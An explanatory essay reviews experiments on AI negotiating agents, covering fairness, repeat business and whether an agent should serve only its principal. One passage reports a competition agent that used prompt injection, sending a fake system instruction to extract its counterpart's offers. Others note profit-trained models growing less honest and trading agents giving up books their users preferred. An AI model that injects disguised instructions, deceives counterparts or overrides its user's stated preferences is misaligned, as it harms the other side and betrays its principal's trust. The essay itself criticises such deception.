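Qian and colleagues' experiment shows how much a total can leave out. They recruited 216 people and put them in groups of three. The chips came in two, three or four colours, and each player started with ten of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. On each of nine turns, one player offered chips of one colour in exchange for chips of another. The other two each decided whether to accept. If both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to make the trade.

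The researchers then replayed the same starting conditions with language models and with Bayesian agents written for the game. A Bayesian agent considers every set of values the other players might have and rules out those that conflict with their responses. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected profit for itself, assuming that others will accept any trade that benefits them at all. It also accepts any trade that benefits it.

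Each group consisted only of people, only of language models or only of Bayesian agents. The Bayesian groups captured 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour game, groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62% and groups of people 59%. Groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents captured 42% to 45% across the versions of the game.

GPT-4o and people reached similar totals in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. Both language models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these proposals. A builder who compared only the totals might conclude that GPT-4o could replace a human negotiator, then find that it gave too much away to a tougher counterpart. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may bargain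 differently.

The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused. This did them little harm, because play moved on to the next turn and a refusal did not make anyone less willing to trade later. People might respond to repeated greedy proposals by refusing reasonable ones too, so the experiment cannot show how a Bayesian agent would do with people. It also cannot show whether the agent would exploit them, because its high score is a total for all three players, and one player's gain at another's expense would not have raised it.

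Qian and colleagues also looked for deals that prevented a player from making better ones later. GPT-4o often committed its chips too early and then could not take a more profitable trade when one came up. Someone who checked only whether each deal was profitable would miss this.

Trading equal numbers of chips does not guarantee that both players gain equally. A one-for-one swap might earn one player 60 cents and the other 5, and neither can see what the other gained. People in such a game judge fairness by the number of chips traded, so an agent could make offers that look even while keeping most of the gain. A test should therefore compare people's fairness ratings with the actual payoffs.

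People's descriptions of their own strategies are a poor substitute for measuring either performance or acceptance. Participants in Qian and colleagues' study said they were maximising profit, cooperating or concentrating on particular colours, but none of these descriptions correlated with how well they did.

### When someone benefits from the agent's earnings

A negotiating agent usually works for a person or firm, but in many experiments nobody receives the points it earns. Fu and colleagues tested whether this affects how people bargain. In March 2026, they brought 78 people, mostly students, into a laboratory at the University of Osaka and assigned 26 to each of three conditions. Some bargained with other people. The rest knew they were bargaining with an AI, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had not trained for this game.

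Each of ten rounds had up to three stages. The first player proposed a division of 100 points in stage 1, the second player in stage 2, and the first player again in stage 3. If they reached no deal, both got zero. Each stage of delay multiplied the value of the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

Backward induction predicts a very uneven deal for players who care only about points. In stage 3, the first player could keep almost all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. The second player would have to offer 60 in stage 2, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. That would leave the second player 40 points, worth 16, so the first player should offer 16 in stage 1 and keep 84.

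People and GPT-5.4 both offered far more than that. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 opening proposals. The table shows people's average opening offer and how often they accepted opening offers below 50.

| Counterpart | People's opening offer | People accepted offers below 50 | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% | 8.5% |
| AI, points go to nobody | 38.2 | 86.0% | 1.9% |
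| AI, points may pay another person | 38.3 | 97.6% | 0% |

People offered an AI about 3.5 points less than they offered a person. Knowing that someone might benefit from the AI's earnings did not make them noticeably more generous, but it made them more willing to accept the AI's offers. They refused 18 of its 129 low opening offers when nobody benefited and 3 of 126 when someone might.

That comparison is unusually clean because nearly all the offers were the same. But the 255 responses came from only 52 people, and Fu and colleagues' main test treats every response as independent. A few people who refused repeatedly could have produced much of the difference.

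Participants in the last condition also had to work out that their decisions could affect someone else, because the researchers told them only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings from another participant. It did half the time, which halved the amount they could expect to lose by refusing and should have made refusals more common. The change in their own incentives is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in acceptance.

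These results matter to a builder who wants to predict acceptance rates. If customers know that an agent represents a small business, tests in which nobody benefits may underestimate how often they will accept its offers. But if people are more willing to accept, a reward-trained agent can also offer them less. GPT-5.4 almost never offered less than 40, so the experiment does not show how low an offer people would accept.

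Negotiations between people failed more often than negotiations with the AI, the opposite of what happened in Deal or No Deal. People reported less anger and disappointment with the AI than with other people, and those negotiating with it were somewhat more likely to say they had probed for the least it would accept, so the lower failure rate need not mean the AI treated people better.

### Whether people would play with the agent again

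A person who accepts one deal with an agent may not want another. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tested whether people's scores or their impressions of an agent better predicted their preferences.

In their game, Coins, two players of different colours move around a small room collecting coins of either colour. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each player can always gain by taking another coin, but the pair does best if both collect only their own colour.

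McKee and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial agents by self-play. They also made a clumsy version of each by replacing half its moves. After playing with an agent, people rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent it seemed. "Competence" here means how able people thought the agent was, not how much reward it earned.

In the first two studies, people met all four agents and said which they preferred. The second study added 2 points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. In the third study, each person met one agent and then chose whether to play another paid round with it or alone. The last two columns show how well a statistical model fitted people's choices, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their values are comparable only within a row.

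| Study | People | What they chose | Fit from score | Fit from impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Preferred agent | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 99 | Preferred agent, no losses | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 301 | Same agent or play alone | 0.10 | 0.24 |

In all three studies, people's impressions of an agent predicted their choices better than their own scores did. People were more likely to play again with an agent they had rated as warm, but its apparent competence made no detectable difference. In the first two studies, they tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent, possibly because a clumsy selfish agent takes fewer of the other player's coins than a skilful one.

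People's preferences may partly cause their ratings, instead of the ratings explaining the preferences. Someone who has just decided that they dislike an agent may call it cold for that reason. Still, the choice people made in the third study is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, because it applied to another paid round.

A negotiation test could offer the same choice after a deal. If the alternative is playing alone, people may return to an exploitative agent because they would earn even less without it. Offering another person as the alternative would show whether they want to deal with the agent or simply want a deal. Testers could also ask people how many points they would give up to switch. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Erlei and others in which many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI even when the choice cost them money.

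Tests for exploitation should also check whether people exploit the agent. Some participants in Coins felt guilty about taking points from the prosocial agents, and one tried not to take too many. A principal cannot count on every customer to feel this way, so the test should record whether people become more demanding when they meet a generous agent again.

### When score and preference come apart

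Hanabi players share a score and cannot see their own cards, so they depend on each other's hints. In 2021, Siu and colleagues used the game to compare SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, with Other-Play, a reinforcement-learning agent designed to work with unfamiliar partners. Twenty-nine people played three games with each, without knowing which was which.

The agents' scores with people did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about teamwork, trust and understanding. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that participants found the learned agent unpredictable and unreliable, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well. The study had too few people to establish that the two agents scored equally, but it shows that people can strongly prefer one partner even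 when any difference in score is too small to detect.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger experiment with more mixed results. In it, 241 people each played with two agents, drawn from eight types. The team's score explained about 12% of the variation in people's teamwork ratings, or about 4% excluding the agent that moved at random.

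People gave SmartBot and Other-Play comparable teamwork ratings, so the preference for SmartBot did not clearly reappear. Some of the highest ratings went to Off-Belief agents, which also learn by reinforcement but whose training discourages private conventions. People's dislike of Other-Play was therefore not a dislike of learned agents in general.

Siu and colleagues also looked for ways to predict ratings without testing people. Measures such as how varied an agent's moves were, or how well it scored with other programs, correlated weakly to moderately with the ratings. Each measure has one value per type of agent, so the correlations rest on only eight types, even though hundreds of people supplied the ratings. The measures may help a builder choose which agents to test, but the correlations are too weak for them to replace testing with people.

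*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses data from 409 people to develop questionnaires for rating how cooperative a partner is. In one of its studies, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The agents' ratings can therefore be compared with those of a human partner, which was not possible in either of Siu and colleagues' experiments.

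Questionnaires come after the game, when people may have forgotten what annoyed them. In the 2025 experiment, players could also press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the information available to the agent showed that the card would fail. A similar button in a negotiation test would link each objection to a particular offer and show whether people began objecting at the agent's first demand or only after it had repeated the demand several times.

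## Deciding how much performance to give up

Testing each agent with people shows a builder how much the principal earns and how much the other side earns. If one agent does better than another on both measures, no view about fairness can justify keeping the worse one.

In the Deal or No Deal study, Comp1 and Comp2 scored lower than Fair on average and also left people with fewer points, so a builder can discard both and choose among DQN, Coop and Fair. Moving from DQN to Coop lowers the principal's score by 0.33 points per game and raises the person's by 0.85. Moving from Coop to Fair lowers the principal's score by another 0.19 and raises the person's by another 0.68.

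One way to choose among the three is to give the person's points a weight *w* and pick the agent with the highest value of

u₁ + w × u₂.

DQN and Fair tie when w, the value a principal places on a point for the other side relative to a point of its own, is about 0.34. Fair is the best choice above that weight and DQN is the best below it. Coop never comes first.

The other way is for the builder to set a floor on what people should get on average, then pick the highest-earning agent that meets it. People left one another with 6.93 points, and only Fair meets a floor at that level. If the builder lowers the floor by half a point, Coop also qualifies, and it earns the principal slightly more than Fair.

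A weight lets a large enough gain for the principal justify any loss to the other side, but a floor rules this out. A floor also fits the idea of exploitation better, because it compares what the agent concedes with what people concede to one another. However, it requires a human comparison group, which many builders don't have.

### When the softer agent earns more

An agent that bargains hard may earn more per deal but less overall, because it closes fewer deals. In Chawla and colleagues' study, the selfish agents closed about 87% as many deals as the fair ones, and would have needed to close at least 92% as many to earn more overall.

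A softer agent can also earn more by keeping its customers. Suppose that after each negotiation a person comes back with probability *r*, and that anyone who leaves never returns. The expected number of negotiations is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − r). An agent that earns *u* each time therefore earns a total of

u / (1 − r).

DQN, a hard negotiator, earned 6.50 points per negotiation, and Fair earned 5.98. If 80% of people returned to DQN after each negotiation, it would earn an average of 32.5 points from each person over the whole relationship. Fair would earn more than that if over about 82% returned to it. These return rates are assumed, not measured.

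| People who return to the hard agent (assumed) | Hard agent's total per person | Return rate above which the fair agent earns more |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5 | 8% |
| 50% | 13.0 | 54% |
| 80% | 32.5 | 82% |
| 95% | 130.0 | 95.4% |

The fair agent earns 8% less each time, so it has to lose 8% fewer people to earn as much in the long run. If the hard agent loses 20 people in every 100, the fair agent can lose about 18.

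The threshold changes little with the gap in earnings. The true gap between DQN and Fair could plausibly be as large as 1.3 points, which would raise the threshold from 82% to about 84%. If the principal values each future negotiation 10% less than the one before, the threshold rises only to 82.5%.

Showing that an agent has passed the threshold is harder. A study needs about 6,000 people per agent to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between return rates of 80% and 82%. Few laboratory studies are that large, but a firm with many customers could compare two agents using its own sales records.

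The calculation also assumes that people who return keep bargaining in the same way. They might learn to resist the hard agent, which would favour the fair one, or learn to push the fair agent for more. If people have nowhere else to go, they may return to both agents equally often, in which case the principal gives up the full 8% by using the fair one.

### Warmth and dominance in 180,000 negotiations

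The largest test of whether a softer manner helps a negotiator is a competition that researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins University ran in early 2025. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts, or plain-language instructions, for language-model negotiators (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*; published in *PNAS* in 2026). The agents were prompted to negotiate rather than trained to do so by reward, and they negotiated only with one another.

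The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round they bargained over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair. Price was the only issue in the chair negotiation, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on the ones that mattered less to them.

GPT-4.5 read each prompt and scored it from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being forceful and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers rated some of the prompts separately as a check. For continuous outcomes such as points, the researchers then fitted the equation

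outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error,

and they used a similar equation for whether the two sides reached a deal.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | More | Fewer, but see below |
| Value claimed, all chair negotiations | More | More |
| Own points, all contract negotiations | More | No significant effect |
| Value created, all contract negotiations | More | No significant effect |
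| Own points, agreed contracts only | Fewer | More |
| Value created, agreed contracts only | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Warm agents did well because they reached agreement more often, but when they did, they got worse terms than colder agents. Once the researchers left out failed negotiations, warmth had no significant effect on "value created" (the two sides' combined gain), so warm agents were not detectably better at finding trades that helped both sides.

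The drawback of dominance is less certain. Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominant agents more often failed to agree, but also that dominance significantly affected only the value an agent claimed.

The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written them more carefully. The scores also measure the instructions, not the agents' behaviour.

Warmth doesn't mean generosity either. A GlobeNewswire (2026) press release on the study describes an agent called Therapist 2.0, which was prompted to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value". It reached deals, claimed a lot of value and left a good impression. Another agent, The Art of the Deal, was instructed to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Its counterparts often walked away, so it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 may have been no less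 selfish than this agent but hid it better.

One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means slipping instructions for a language model into the text it reads. The agent sent a message, disguised as a system instruction, that asked the counterpart to list its offers from first to last and promised to keep the answers hidden. This trick put the agent in the bottom 12% for the impression it made on counterparts, which lowered its overall ranking because the competition counted impressions as well as value. A principal who cared only about price would not have had this reason to reject the agent.

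### Ruthless instructions in Anthropic's markets

Experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give less support to a soft approach. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that 69 employees joined in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then traded the employees' belongings without consulting them again. In the market whose deals the company honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

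Some employees asked for aggressive bargaining, but it made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. After adjusting for this, the gain was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for it did not pay less.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. The researchers then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

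Instructions apparently still had some effect. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their users had ranked lower, so that everyone would get one.

These results can be reconciled with those of the MIT competition, where warmth helped agents avoid failed negotiations and dominance helped them get better terms in the deals they made. On a trading floor, an agent whose deal falls through can approach someone else, so a refusal probably does little harm, as with the Bayesian agents that Qian and colleagues tested.

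The cooperative book traders gave up books their users would have preferred, whereas Therapist 2.0 was friendly but had instructions to concede as little as possible. Evidence that a friendly manner improves an agent's results therefore does not show that generosity does.

The counterparts may matter too, since Claude agents may have put up with ruthless bargaining that the competition's more varied agents walked away from. In Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly.

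The three experiments don't directly show how people would respond to a reward-trained negotiator, because their agents followed instructions and negotiated with other agents. A model prompted to be ruthless produces its own version of a ruthless negotiator, but reward training can produce tactics that nobody described, including ones that look polite.

### How quickly counterparts harden

The repeat-dealing calculation holds an agent's earnings per negotiation constant, but counterparts can become tougher within hours. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, entered five agents in the last days of a live competition called GLEE, in which agents bargain, trade and persuade in a shared pool of other agents and people. At one point, bargaining opponents accepted 45% of these agents' near-equal offers, but eighteen hours later the same opponents accepted only 33%. Galat and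 Rizoiu's best predictions of what opponents would accept came from halving the weight of old observations every four hours.

This may have happened because other entrants were tuning their agents to demand more as the competition neared its end. It was probably not retaliation, since near-equal offers are hardly harsh. An agent that behaves well may still face tougher counterparts because of what others in the market are doing.

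Galat and Rizoiu also tested what happens when a seller exaggerates. In each game, a seller recommended products to a buyer over 20 rounds. Some were good and the rest were worthless. Let *p* be the chance that a product is good, *v* its value if it is, and *c* its price. If the seller recommends every good product and a fraction *q* of the bad ones, a buyer who follows every recommendation breaks even at

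q = p / (1 − p) × (v / c − 1).

For example, if half the products are good and a good one is worth 1.5 times its price, the buyer breaks even when the seller recommends half of the bad ones. If the formula gives more than 1, the buyer profits on average even when the seller recommends everything.

The researchers randomly varied how often their sellers recommended bad products. Where buyers could follow every recommendation without losing money on average, recommending every product raised sales to 81% of products, from 61% with honest recommendations. Where following every recommendation would lose buyers money, recommending every product lowered sales by about 7 percentage points.

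Across all the games, a seller that recommended everything sold 78% of its products in the first round. By the sixth round it sold 46%, the same as an honest seller. A seller that meets each buyer only once gets the full benefit of exaggerating, while one that depends on repeat business soon loses much of it.

A softer approach did not always improve the agent's results. In another randomised test, Galat and Rizoiu capped their main agent's demands at the level of the three top-ranked agents, about 57% or 58% of the total. Negotiations took 3.8 rounds instead of 4.5, but the agent's share did not measurably change. They dropped the cap because it brought no gain. A principal who also cared about the other side's time might have kept it, since it caused no clear loss.

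Rankings are a poor measure of how much performance such a change gives up. The main agent fell from 11th of 460 in bargaining to 96th of 488 in two days, although its bargaining policy stayed the same and it still got about 49% of the total. A builder who had made the agent more generous that week might have blamed the fall on that change.

### Worse deals that people did not notice

Project Deal suggests that people may not notice when an agent gets the better of them, so a principal may not be able to rely on complaints to show when the agent has gone too far. Anthropic ran four markets with the same employees and goods, and honoured the deals from one of them. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

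For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. In one case, it sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The employees rated deals with Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 meant fair to both, deals averaged 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

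The price differences were clear enough to measure, but the fairness ratings did not reflect them. This does not prove that nobody could tell the difference. Twenty-eight people are too few to detect a modest preference, and an average of 4 can combine deals that were unfair to one side with deals that were unfair to the other. The participants were also volunteers from a single company.

A person may accept a deal and call it fair when it isn't, because people know what they paid but seldom what someone with a better negotiator would have paid for the same thing. To find out whether an agent takes too much, a builder has to compare its deals with similar ones.

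### Should an agent serve only its principal?

Developers have not settled how an agent should weigh the two sides. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests. According to 凤凰网, the company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of other agents. It has explored having the user sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

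There is a good case for an agent that serves its principal alone. The principal chose the agent to get a good deal, while the other side can refuse, bargain back or send its own agent. The agent usually doesn't know what the other side needs, so its attempts at fairness may be poor guesses. If it quietly gives something away, its principal loses out without being consulted. The cooperative book traders may have made their market kinder, but a user who badly wanted a particular book could reasonably object.

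A one-sided agent may make negotiations more equal when it represents the weaker side. The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями* reports Vaccaro's view that capable agents could give professional negotiating skills to people who can't afford to hire a negotiator. She also sees a risk that the best models will go mainly to wealthy users and widen the gap.

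The counterargument is that the other side is less able to protect itself than this argument requires. People can't refuse a deal for being bad if they don't recognise that it is. Tricks such as prompt injection stop the other side's agent from representing its user at all. Some of the damage also falls on people outside the negotiation, because buyers who have dealt with exaggerating sellers may stop trusting honest ones.

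These objections are stronger against deception than against hard bargaining. A principal can fairly expect its agent to ask for a good price, keep its price limit private and turn down a poor offer. It has a much weaker claim to an agent that lies or tricks the other side into revealing secrets. The most defensible arrangement is for the agent to work for its principal within fixed rules of conduct, and for the principal to decide whether the agent should be more generous than those rules require.

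Instructions alone may not keep an agent within those limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' models were rated less honest after training for profit, although nobody had asked them to mislead. The limits therefore have to be built into the reward, or into code that checks each message and offer before the agent sends it.

### One-off sales, supplier contracts and consumer disputes

In a one-off sale between strangers, the seller has no repeat business to protect, so an agent's only reason to bargain less hard is the risk of losing the deal. This is why Green and Plunkett's simulated eBay seller could profit from rejecting generous buyers. Any wider damage falls mostly on other sellers, so the platform has more reason than the principal to set limits. A principal who wants to treat buyers better than the market demands should expect to earn less.

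The case for a fair agent is stronger in supplier contracts. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents for supplier deals, according to GlobeNewswire. Supplier relationships can last for years, so keeping even slightly more suppliers could outweigh a lower payoff per contract. But a supplier that depends on one large buyer may keep signing whatever the terms, so its renewals are not evidence of fair treatment. The buyer could instead compare the agent's contracts with those its own staff used to negotiate.

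Consumer disputes are different because the customer may already have a right to the money. Suppose a firm owes a customer a $100 refund and its agent settles for $60. If the builder sets the value of no deal at zero, the settlement counts as a $60 gain for the customer, and it raises the agreement rate and the Nash product. But the customer has lost $40 relative to what the firm owes. The customer also can't take the claim to a competitor, so they may accept $60 just to be finished with it.

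An agent that handles refunds for a firm should pay valid claims in full and bargain only over what is really in doubt. An agent that works for the customer can press much harder, because the firm knows its own policies and loses little by refusing a weak claim. It still shouldn't invent a fault to get a refund.
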